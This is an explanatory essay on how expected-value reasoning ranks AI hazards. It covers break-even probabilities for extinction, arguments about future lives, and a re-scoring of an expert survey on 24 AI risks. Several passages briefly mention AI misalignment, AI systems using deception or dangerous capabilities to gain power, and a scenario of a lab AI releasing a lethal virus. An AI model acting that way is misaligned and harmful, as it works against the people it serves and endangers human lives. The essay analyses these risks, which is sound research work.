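# How extinction comes to dominate expected-value rankings of AI hazards

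## How does expected value rank hazards, and when does extinction come first?

Artificial intelligence could cause many kinds of harm, including fraud, job losses, engineered pandemics and human extinction. Governments, companies and charities cannot work on all of these at once, so they rank them. A common method multiplies the probability of each harm by its size and puts the largest product first. A well-known and disputed consequence is that a very small chance of human extinction can outrank a large harm that is certain to happen. Whether it does depends on a few numbers and on choices about what to count, especially whether the loss from extinction includes the people who would otherwise have lived in the future.

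### Expected loss

A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies both definitions, which come from safety engineering, to AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) takes its definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international product safety standards. The word "combines" is vague, but most analysts multiply probability by severity to get the expected loss.

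Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain that an expected value is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. Suppose an AI system running a power grid has a 10% chance of a failure that kills 100 people and a 1% chance of one that kills 5,000. The expected loss is 10 plus 50, or 60 deaths. This figure is an average over many imaginary grids of the same kind, and most of it comes from the rarer failure.

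Mathematicians have calculated such averages since the 17th century, but calling them "risk" is newer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this usage entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. Research on AI uses it too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk, cites ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, for the principle of ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact and allocating effort in proportion to expected harm.

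Adding up losses requires a common unit. Counting deaths works for explosions and epidemics, but many AI hazards instead cause people to lose money, privacy or political freedom. A life-equivalent is the amount of any harm that someone judges as bad as one death. A person who thinks 50 wrongful imprisonments are as bad as one death would count 1,000 of them as 20 life-equivalents.

A non-lethal hazard's rank can change a great deal with the exchange rate between deaths and other harms, even if its probability stays the same. On the severity scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, more than 1 million deaths and more than $100 billion in financial losses both count as "catastrophic". Treating those thresholds as equivalent values a death at $100,000. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules, and at that rate $100 billion equals 10,000 deaths, a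 hundredth of the scale's threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and they needed some scale to compare such different harms. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, reports the more basic objection that any single scale, whether in money or in years of healthy life, rests on controversial value assumptions.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

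Extinction means the death of all humans, with no human descendants. Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three such outcomes. The first is that humanity could die out. The second is that civilisation could collapse and never recover, though some people survive. The third, which they call permanent disempowerment, is that people could survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose any real influence over civilisation's direction.

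Disempowerment need not kill anyone, so a ranking by expected deaths could give it a score of zero. A higher score requires deciding how many deaths it is as bad as. Extinction is easier to count because its death toll is at least the roughly 8 billion people now alive. The arithmetic below therefore uses only extinction.

### Three hazards

Consider three invented hazards. One is a harm that is certain to happen and is as bad as 1 million deaths. Another is a disaster that would kill 10 million people and has a 2% chance of happening. The last is extinction, with a probability of one in a million. Counting only the people alive today, the expected losses are:

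| Hazard | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss (life-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain harm | 100% | 1 million | 1,000,000 |
| Disaster | 2% | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Extinction | 1 in a million | 8 billion | 8,000 |

Extinction comes last by a wide margin. It would kill 800 times as many people as the disaster, but the disaster is 20,000 times as likely. Anyone who believes these numbers and cares only about present people should rank the certain harm first.

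An expected loss of 8,000 is still substantial, and physicists have argued over a similar figure. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, in the United States, two groups examined whether it might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would consume the Earth. Dar and colleagues argued from astronomical data that the probability was below 2 in 100 million over ten years, and called this bound safe. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied it by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The most conservative bound from the other group, Busza and colleagues, gave 60,000 expected deaths. These were upper limits rather than estimates, and there were good theoretical reasons to think the true risk was zero. Kent argued that the limits were not reassuring by themselves, since no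 government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

Alvaro de Rujula, who led the panel at the European laboratory CERN, called the multiplication "absurd". His objection is understandable, because 120 deaths is only an average and the actual result would be either no deaths or everyone's. Kent defended the multiplication with two premises. The first is that rational people are normally averse to risk, so a gamble is at least as bad as its average result. The second is that the deaths of N people are at least N times as bad as the death of one. Together they imply that a 2-in-100-million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. The second premise is weaker. Someone who thinks that each further death adds less and less to the badness of a catastrophe can reject it, and Kent's conclusion then no longer follows.

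### The break-even rule

How likely would extinction have to be to come first? Write p for its probability, L for the loss it would cause, and R for the expected loss of a rival hazard. Extinction outranks the rival when

p × L > R, which is the same as p > R / L.

R / L is the break-even probability. For the certain harm it is 1 million divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 8,000. For the disaster it is 200,000 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 40,000. The one-in-a-million chance in the example is far below both.

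Extinction can still rank first at that probability if L is larger. Solving the same inequality for L gives L > R / p, so L must exceed 1 million divided by one in a million, or 1 trillion lives. Overtaking the disaster alone would take 200 billion. Only 8 billion people are alive today, so the rest of the loss, 992 billion lives, must be the lives of future people who would never exist if humanity died out.

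Beyond 1 trillion future lives, the ranking quickly becomes lopsided. Kent's crude estimate is that 10^17 future lives are at stake, which gives the one-in-a-million chance of extinction an expected loss of 100 billion life-equivalents. A hazard certain to kill half of the people now alive would score only 4 billion. Extinction then dominates, meaning that it ranks first whatever the plausible size of the other harms, so better estimates of those harms would not change which hazard comes first.

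Extinction can also rank first if L stays at 8 billion and the probability rises. At 1 in 8,000, its expected loss equals that of the certain harm. At 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 8 million. At 1%, it is 80 million present lives, which is 80 times the certain harm and 400 times the disaster, without counting any future people. A probability of 1% is plausible by the standards of this debate, since Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament estimate of roughly 3% for AI extinction this century.

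People who rank extinction first may therefore do so for unrelated reasons. Someone who gives it a 1% chance can rank it above the other two hazards without counting future generations, but someone who gives it a one-in-a-million chance has to count them. Intermediate combinations are also possible. For example, a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 100 billion lives has the same expected loss as the certain harm.

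The ranking depends on R as much as on p and L, and R depends on the exchange rate for life-equivalents. Suppose a critic argues that this rate understates the certain harm by a factor of 100, and that the harm is really as bad as 100 million deaths. If only present people count, the break-even probability rises from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 80, and a 1% chance of extinction would rank slightly below the certain harm.

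Analysts also have some freedom in how they draw the boundaries between hazards. Expected loss is a sum over all of a hazard's outcomes, and real categories of AI risk tend to have several. If the same kind of AI failure could cause both the disaster and the extinction in the example, its expected loss would be 208,000 lives counting only present people, and 1.2 million counting extinction as a loss of 1 trillion lives. On the larger figure, this combined hazard would rank first largely because of extinction, which its name might not mention.

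### Ranking hazards and ranking actions

A hazard's expected loss measures how much is at stake, but not how much anyone can do about it or at what cost. Measuring that requires dividing the expected loss an action would avert by the action's cost. A hazard's tractability is the share of it that a given effort can remove.

Suppose $1 billion could buy a 1% cut in the certain harm, a halving of the probability of the disaster, or a halving of the probability of extinction. Counting only present people, these projects would avert 10,000, 100,000 and 4,000 life-equivalents respectively. The money should go to the disaster, although the certain harm is five times as large. As the assumed loss from extinction grows, the extinction project overtakes the disaster project at 200 billion lives, but extinction becomes the largest hazard only at 1 trillion. Cost can also change the order. If halving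 the extinction risk took only $20 million, that project would avert 200 life-equivalents per million dollars, against 100 for the disaster project, and would be the best buy while extinction was still the smallest of the three hazards.

The survey by Saeri and colleagues contains an example of this mismatch. Experts estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, first if organisations carried on as usual and then if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The mean estimate fell from 18% to 11% for power concentration, and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics, meaning a race between AI developers or states. On average, the experts considered power concentration the more likely catastrophe but expected precautions to reduce the risk from competitive dynamics more. This comparison is tentative because the experts received only a brief description of the precautions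 and may have pictured different policies. Across the survey, the larger reductions may also partly reflect higher starting estimates, which had further to fall.

Economists who study catastrophe spending start by evaluating actions. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $646 billion even at a low value per life and a steep discount for delay. The benefit therefore exceeds the cost, and about 80% of it goes to Americans already alive. The result depends mostly on the 0.1-point reduction, which they defend as easy to reach but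 don't derive in detail.

In the model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the best level of spending depends on the product of three factors: how far the risk falls when spending rises (its tractability), how large the risk is, and how much people value their remaining lives. With cautious round numbers for each, the best level is about 1.8% of GDP a year. With the model's central assumptions, including a 1% extinction risk, it is 15.8%. Neither figure gives any weight to future generations. But when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best level can be zero.

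A project can also pass a cost-benefit test without ranking first. Shulman and Thornley compare the benefits of their package with its cost, and many other public projects would pass the same test. The forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* compares causes more directly, using dollars per life-equivalent saved for work on existential risks, global health, animal welfare and other causes. Its estimate for current lives alone puts existential-risk work at about the same cost-effectiveness as the rest. The post describes this as a quick first pass, and the result is sensitive to the assumed tractability and to how much an animal's life counts. Still, it suggests that concern for present people can justify work on extinction without putting that work clearly ahead of everything else.

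Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, showed that even when actions are ranked correctly by value for money, funding them in order until the money runs out fails to buy the most safety if their effects are uncertain and correlated. For example, two projects may both rank near the top because they guard against the same failure, but once one is funded, the other may have little left to prevent. Cox's remedy is to choose the whole set of projects together, as an investor chooses a portfolio.

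## Why do some researchers count extinction as an astronomical loss?

In the three-hazard example, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction ranks first only if more than 1 trillion lives are at stake, nearly all of them future ones. Researchers who call the loss astronomical think the real number is far above a trillion and that each life counts in full. Their argument grew out of a thought experiment about nuclear war.

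### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He believed most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If some people survived and rebuilt, nearly all of human history would still lie ahead.

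With today's population, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion people and the larger one 80 million more. Parfit claims that the last 80 million deaths make a bigger difference than all the others, because they also prevent all later generations from being born. This assumes that the survivors of the smaller war recover. If killing 99% also ended civilisation permanently, much of the difference would disappear.

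Parfit guessed correctly about most people. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied how 2,507 people in Britain and the United States judge such catastrophes. Participants wanted humanity to prevent extinction, but most did not find it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction that allowed recovery. More participants found extinction uniquely bad when the
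species was an animal. Perhaps people think mainly about the dying when they picture a human catastrophe, but about the species when they picture an animal one.

Pointing out the scale of extinction doesn't seem to make people prioritise preventing it much more. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, researchers asked Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become the highest priority, which is close to asking for a break-even probability. Some participants first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. The researchers hoped this comparison would show how much more is at stake in extinction, but it did not change how highly people prioritised preventing it.

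Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, gives reasons to distrust gut feelings about very long futures. People respond weakly to differences between very large numbers and neglect small changes in probability, so a gut feeling about a billion years is unlikely to reflect how long that is. He prefers to calculate, but the calculation also needs moral premises, and he defends several of them by appealing to intuitions about simpler cases.

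### From a thought experiment to numbers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives were at stake, which Parfit had not done. *Astronomical Waste* starts from the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which is about 10^13 (1 followed by 13 zeros). According to one speculative design, computers built around a star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. If simulated people are possible, each star could therefore support 10^25 of them, and the supercluster 10^38. Bostrom also gave a lower figure for readers who doubt that people can be simulated. With 10 billion biological people around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23, and over 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling it.

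Bostrom concluded that numbers like these are a stronger reason to make technology safe than to hurry it along. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically change the date of settlement by years or decades. If a settled supercluster would flourish for 1 billion years, raising the probability of ever settling it by 1 percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay. His rule of thumb, called maxipok, is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

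### The premises

Other philosophers have restated this argument with different numbers but much the same premises. Each premise raises its own question:

| Premise | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| The future could hold vast numbers of lives. | What do the published estimates assume? |
| Those lives count as much as present ones. | Whose lives count, and what follows extinction? |
| Value adds up, so twice as many good lives are twice as good. | Is there a limit to how much an outcome can count? |
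| Surviving the present danger gives a real chance of that future. | Does humanity face other risks later? |
| Expected value is the right way to rank options. | May people ignore very small probabilities? |

Ranking extinction first at a probability of one in a million takes all five premises. At 1%, the deaths of present people are enough.

### How many lives could there be?

The simplest estimates assume that humans never settle beyond Earth. Our World in Data's *The future is vast* (2022) starts from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about 1 million years. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, which leaves 800,000. If 11 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 88 years, 100 trillion people will be born in that time. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, reaches a similar total and calls it conservative. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk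 Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), assumes a smaller population of 1 billion that lasts for the billion years the Earth may stay habitable, which gives 10^16 lives.

The larger estimates add space settlement or digital minds, meaning conscious computer programs that matter morally as people do.

| Who and where | Lives | Source | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on Earth | 10^14 | Our World in Data; Newberry | 11 billion people, for about as long as a mammal species lasts |
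| People on Earth | 10^16 | Bostrom, 2013 | 1 billion people for 1 billion years |
| People on Earth | 1.25 × 10^17 | Our World in Data | 11 billion people for 1 billion years |
| People across the Solar System | 10^27 | Newberry | The Sun's full output supports 2 billion times the Earth's population |
| People across the reachable universe | 10^32 | Bostrom, 2013 | One habitable planet per 1,000 stars, with 1 billion people for 1 billion years |
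| People across the reachable universe | 10^45 | Newberry | Settlement of about 4 billion galaxies |
| Digital minds on Earth | 10^18 | Newberry | 1% of the Earth's sunlight powers them |
| Digital minds across the reachable universe | 10^52 | Bostrom, 2013 | Star-powered computers run simulated brains |
| Digital minds across the reachable universe | 10^54 | Newberry | 1% of starlight powers them, at 20 watts each |

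Bostrom gives his two figures for the universe in years of life, 10^34 and 10^54, so the number of lives assumes 100 years per life. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives higher figures, which Newberry reports as 10^35 biological lives and 10^58 digital ones. One reason for the increase appears in the passage quoted in the forum post *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*. Bostrom now supposes that one star in ten, instead of one in a thousand, has a planet that people could live on, though nobody knows the right fraction.

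Newberry's paper is a working draft, and some of its arithmetic is wrong. He says he multiplies the Solar System's capacity, about 2 × 10^19 lives per century, by the number of stars in the Milky Way to get the galaxy's capacity. With at least 100 billion stars that comes to 10^30, but he writes 10^25, and the error carries over into his figure for the reachable universe. For a sceptical reader who gives the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance of settlement and rules out anything further, he calculates 10^28 expected lives, but the inputs give only 10^23. These mistakes don't affect the ranking of the three hazards, because 10^23 is still 100 billion times the trillion lives needed for extinction to rank first.

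A more important difference is between the number of lives that could exist and the expected number. Newberry points out that Bostrom's figures in *Superintelligence* are for lives that could exist. An expected number weights each possible future by its probability, and the largest futures tend to dominate the sum. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) show why in *The case for strong longtermism*. Their example starts with 10 billion people per century for 1 million years. A 50% chance of no future people only halves the expected number, whereas a 1% chance of 1 trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies it by 100. Newberry's overall estimate is 10^30 expected future lives. Greaves and MacAskill consider 10^24 a reasonable minimum, but they repeat their calculations with 10^18 and 10^14 so that their case does not rest entirely on space settlement and digital minds.

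A statistical argument, the Doomsday Argument, also counts against expecting so many people. About 117 billion people have been born so far, and if 10^16 more were to follow, everyone alive today would be among roughly the first 0.001% of all people ever born. According to the argument, that would be a surprising coincidence, so a vast future is unlikely. Newberry replies that philosophers disagree about whether the argument works, that we have other evidence about the future, and that the argument actually implies an infinite expected number of people.

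His point about infinity is weaker than it looks. Under the Doomsday Argument, the chance that the final total is more than k times the total so far is about 1 in k, so the average is infinite only if the total has no upper limit. If the limit is 10^54, Newberry's largest figure, the average is about 12 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would still outrank the certain harm, but by a factor of 12 instead of many orders of magnitude.

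### Should every future life count in full?

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom assumes that a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. The claim about timing is easier to defend. Beckstead repeats an example of Parfit's in which someone buries broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it, suffering the same injury whether this happens 10 or 110 years later. Discounting harms by 5% a year would make the earlier injury count as more than 100 times as bad, which Beckstead finds very implausible.

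People disagree much more about whether it matters that a person never comes to exist. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, and not being born deprives nobody of anything. Bostrom granted in 2003 that, on a simple version of this view, extinction is a very important concern but does not dominate all others.

Beckstead calculates the value of the future by dividing history into periods, scoring each one and adding up the scores. This works only if a period's contribution to the total does not depend on what happens in the others. He defends that assumption with a story in which world leaders decide to fund an asteroid deflection system, mostly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that life on Earth was planted by people in an unreachable region of spacetime, who were very numerous and had wonderful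 lives. It would be odd for the leaders to decide that the system now matters less because the universe has already contained so much good. The story is persuasive about past good, but someone could accept it and still think that the millionth good century ahead of us adds less than the first.

The sum is also large and positive only if future lives are good on balance. Bostrom states this assumption openly in both papers and calls it weak, since an advanced civilisation could presumably give people decent lives, though *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) describes it as implicit in his and Beckstead's work. The preprint's main objection is more serious. Forecasts in many fields become unreliable within decades, so perhaps nobody has any idea whether life will be good in a million years. If good and bad futures are equally likely and equally large, they cancel out and only the deaths of present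 people remain. In the three-hazard example, extinction would then return to last place, with 8,000 expected deaths.

However, the cancellation has to be almost exact. If 10^16 future lives were worth an average of just over one ten-thousandth of a present life, together they would still be worth more than 1 trillion present lives. Unreliable forecasts are a good reason to lower the average greatly, but they don't show that it is zero.

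### The chance of getting there

Avoiding one catastrophe does not guarantee a long future, so Beckstead guesses at the odds. He gives humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting 1 billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of spreading to other stars and lasting 100 trillion years. Together these give at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting 100 trillion years, which is at least 10 billion expected years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth at least 10,000 years of civilisation. Making the present century go twice as well would be worth only 100 years, if future centuries are about as good as this one.

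Beckstead argues that anyone who put either chance below 1% would be claiming to know more about the future than people do. Nobody can rule out such a future, but that does not make 1% a cautious figure. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that continuing risks in later centuries could make the expected future much shorter.

Multiplying by these chances also assumes that expected value is the right guide, even when a project will almost certainly make no difference. Beckstead says his argument relies on this assumption. Bostrom mentions in a note that extremely small chances and infinite values raise unresolved problems, and Greaves and MacAskill list the treatment of very small probabilities as an assumption their case may require.

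### Bostrom's conservative case

Bostrom's best-known calculation uses the smallest of his estimates, 10^16 lives on Earth. Suppose that some action reduces existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point. As a probability, that is

0.000001 × 0.01 = 10^-8, or 1 in 100 million.

Multiplying by the lives at stake gives

10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8, or 100 million lives.

He repeats the exercise with 10^52 digital lives, a 1% chance that this figure is right, and a risk reduction of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. He values that reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, but his inputs multiply to 10^30 lives, which is 10 billion times more.

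The conservative version is less cautious than it appears, because Bostrom treats 10^16, the number of people who could live on Earth, as the expected number. If humanity had only a 1% chance of lasting the full billion years after escaping the present danger, and shorter futures counted for nothing, the 100 million lives would shrink to 1 million. Bostrom could answer that he has left out space settlement. A 1 in 10^16 chance of his 10^32 biological lives would restore the original figure, though few people would want an argument to depend on a probability that small.

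In the three-hazard example, counting 10^16 lives as lost raises the expected loss from extinction from 8,000 lives to 10 billion, even though its probability is still one in a million. The certain harm stays at 1 million and the disaster at 200,000. Extinction moves from last place to first, with 10,000 times the expected loss of the certain harm, and its break-even probability against that harm falls from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 10 billion. With the 1% chance of a full future included, its expected loss would still be 100 times that of the certain harm.

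This comparison counts future people only in the row for extinction, but the other hazards could affect them too. If the certain harm made later extinction more likely by one in a million, perhaps by weakening governments, its expected loss would rise by 10 billion life-equivalents and match that of the extinction risk. The same would be true of the disaster if, when it occurred, it raised the chance of extinction by 1 in 20,000. Beckstead acknowledges leaving such "ripple effects" out of his comparison. Bostrom thinks that saving 1 billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its effect on existential risk, good or bad, than through the lives themselves. With stakes this large, a hazard's rank depends mostly on how it changes the chance of extinction, which is very hard to estimate for hazards such as fraud or job losses.

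### From the size of the loss to the best use of money

Greaves and MacAskill take the argument from hazards to actions. They defend strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future, by which they mean roughly everything more than a century away. To show this, they need projects that do more good for the far future than the best projects do in the near term. Their benchmark is bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then estimate what $100 would achieve elsewhere, for three expected numbers of future lives:

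| Use of $100 | 10^14 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^24 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing health systems for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Reducing risks from advanced AI | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

With 10^14 future lives, bednets easily beat the asteroid search and narrowly beat pandemic preparation. Only the AI project still beats bednets, by a factor of 4,000, but it has the weakest evidence. The asteroid figure uses astronomers' estimates of impact rates and the cost of telescopes. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, which is below the usual expert estimates, and judge that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove a hundredth of that risk. When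 they wrote, the only major foundation focused on the problem spent under $30 million a year on it, and they call this neglect crucial to their argument. In a better-funded field, the next $1 billion would probably achieve less.

On their figures, the AI project could beat bednets without an astronomically large future. If the catastrophe killed everyone, $100 would save an expected 0.008 lives among people now alive, about a third of what bednets achieve. The AI project would overtake bednets once 25 billion lives were at stake, around three times the present population. The asteroid search would need about 8 × 10^16 lives at stake to do the same.

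## How do experts' rankings of AI hazards treat extinction?

The one-in-a-million chance of extinction in the three-hazard example is made up, and Greaves and MacAskill assumed a chance of at least 0.1% for AI. Experts have given much higher figures, but often in answer to questions about something broader than extinction. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their 272 experts for a separate probability of extinction. Other researchers have asked about extinction or permanent loss of control, usually without ranking it against other hazards such as fraud and unemployment.

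### How the experts scored 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all three. Experts rated the severity only of risks they claimed to know about, so the number rating each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

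For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was in the five years to September 2030. The researchers described every level in ten areas of harm, including privacy, civil rights and democracy. For physical harm and financial loss, the descriptions are:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
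| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

The top level, level 5, has no upper limit. An expert who fears an AI-assisted epidemic that kills 2 million people puts points there, as does one who fears that everyone will die. Extinction can therefore score no higher than a catastrophe that kills one four-thousandth as many people.

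The researchers rank the risks by averaging the levels. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, includes a worked example in which a risk has 20 points on negligible, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic. Multiplying each level's number (from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic) by its share of the points gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to a mean severity of 2.55.

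This score averages levels that go up in steps of one, while the deaths they describe go up by factors of hundreds or thousands, so it doesn't measure expected deaths. Suppose a hazard has a 50% chance of killing 2 million people and otherwise does no harm. It scores (0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × 1) = 3, the same as a hazard that is certain to kill ten people, even though its expected death toll is 1 million.

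The three-hazard example also gets odd scores. The certain harm is as bad as 1 million deaths, which puts it on the border between the top two levels, so it scores at least 4. The disaster, with its 2% chance of killing 10 million people, scores 1.08. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction scores 1.000004. Even a 1% chance of extinction would score only 1.04, below the disaster, although its expected deaths would be 400 times as high. Giving the top level a bigger number wouldn't change that order, because both outcomes fall in the top level and the disaster is twice as likely.

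A scale like this has a practical advantage. On a scale proportional to deaths, most of the familiar harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, would have been too small to tell apart. Some philosophers also defend a ceiling on how much any outcome can count, a view called bounded utility. But here the ceiling comes from the questionnaire's design, and experts who think extinction is thousands of times worse than a million deaths could not express that in their severity ratings.

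### Re-scoring the published results

The five risks with the highest mean severity have similar scores. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI skills that could cause mass harm, such as deception, hacking or weapons design. Saeri and colleagues label "power concentration" as power centralization, and it includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. All the figures assume that organisations carry on as usual, without new precautions.

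| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% confidence interval) | Mean if the top level counts 10 | Mean if the top level counts 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 4.57 | 23.9 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 4.32 | 19.3 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 4.54 | 23.4 |
| Power concentration | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 4.37 | 20.6 |
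| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 4.08 | 15.6 |

The last two columns need only the published mean and the chance of catastrophe. If the top level counts S instead of 5, every point of probability on that level contributes more, and the rest of the average stays the same:

new mean = old mean + chance of catastrophe × (S − 5).

When catastrophe is scored as 5, competitive dynamics scores 0.02 higher than power concentration, but its chance of catastrophe is 1.4 percentage points lower. If catastrophe is instead scored as S, power concentration moves ahead once 0.014 × (S − 5) exceeds 0.02, at an S of about 6.4. Because the published figures are rounded, the crossing point could be anywhere from about 5.7 to 7.3. The researchers could therefore have changed the order by making the last step on their scale larger than the others.

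As S grows, the initial means matter less and the ranking approaches the order of the catastrophe probabilities, which are also uncertain. All five confidence intervals include the range from 16.9% to 18.1%, so another panel of similar experts could easily have put the risks in a different order. This overlap is a good reason not to give much weight to the difference between first and fourth place, though it doesn't prove that the risks are equally likely to end in catastrophe.

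Different experts also rated different risks. Of the 272 experts, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 68 in competitive dynamics. If specialists in one field are more pessimistic than specialists in another, the ranking will partly reflect that difference. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about the areas they work in.

### Misalignment against false information

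AI misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human goals or values, is the risk people most often associate with extinction, but it did not make the top five. Saeri and colleagues report that precautions would cut its chance of catastrophe by 8 percentage points to 9%, so the chance without them is about 17%. False information, in fifth place, has a 12.8% chance.

Misalignment thus has a higher chance of catastrophe than false information but a lower mean. Experts must have put relatively more points on the lower levels for misalignment, or fewer on the severe level just below the top. Raising S, the value of the top level, would eventually reverse the order. The S required depends on misalignment's mean, which is at least 1.68 with 17 points on catastrophic. At that minimum, where the other 83 points are all on negligible, misalignment would overtake false information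 at an S of about 47, so the required S can be no higher than that. If misalignment's true chance of catastrophe is 16%, which rounding allows, the limit rises to about 61.

Even 47 would be a low value for the top level if the aim is to weigh risks by the number of deaths. Level 3 covers up to 99 casualties and level 5 starts above 1 million deaths, a ratio of at least 10,000. A proper conversion would also have to rescale level 4, which would require the full distribution of points for each risk.

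This reversal is weak evidence about the risks, since misalignment's 17% lies inside false information's confidence interval of 8.9% to 18.1%. It is also of very little use for judging extinction risk, because an expert might put 17% on the catastrophic category whether they think AI agents could cause $100 billion of damage, kill 5 million people, or kill everyone. In the written comments, one expert described an AI system in a laboratory creating a virus that leaks and kills humanity, while another expected many narrow systems to cause smaller economic and social harms.

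Isolating extinction would require knowing what share of each risk's catastrophes would be extinctions. Suppose the share is 1 in 100 for misalignment and 1 in 10,000 for false information. The chances of extinction would then be 0.17% and about 0.0013%, and the expected deaths from extinction, counting only people alive today, would be 13.6 million and about 100,000. The two risks are 4 percentage points apart in the published figures, but here they would differ more than a hundredfold. These shares are made up, and the survey can't confirm or rule them out.

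The top level is a poor stand-in for extinction, as the results with precautions show. With precautions, experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 12% for environmental harm, which includes the energy use and carbon emissions of data centres, and at 9% for misalignment. With a large enough S, environmental harm would rank above misalignment. Continental-scale environmental damage also counts as catastrophic, so the experts were not saying that data centres are likelier than misaligned AI to kill everyone by 2030, which few people believe.

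Extinction risk is also spread over several categories. The definition of dangerous capabilities includes mass harm from misaligned systems, and the definition of misalignment includes systems that use dangerous capabilities to gain power. Competitive dynamics and governance failure could lead to either. One expert, commenting on governance failure, said that companies might rush to build AI powerful enough to cause human extinction because they would not be liable for the result. A single entry for extinction would have to combine parts of all these categories without double counting.

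### Why so many catastrophes?

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If the 18 were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the results this way, because they did not ask for a joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. Still, the figures are surprisingly high if one thinks of a catastrophe as a million deaths.

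The results are less surprising given that a risk can reach the top level through financial loss alone, without any deaths. The researchers originally set the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test with six experts showed that some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. A risk that already costs tens of billions of dollars a year needs only a several-fold increase to reach the new threshold.

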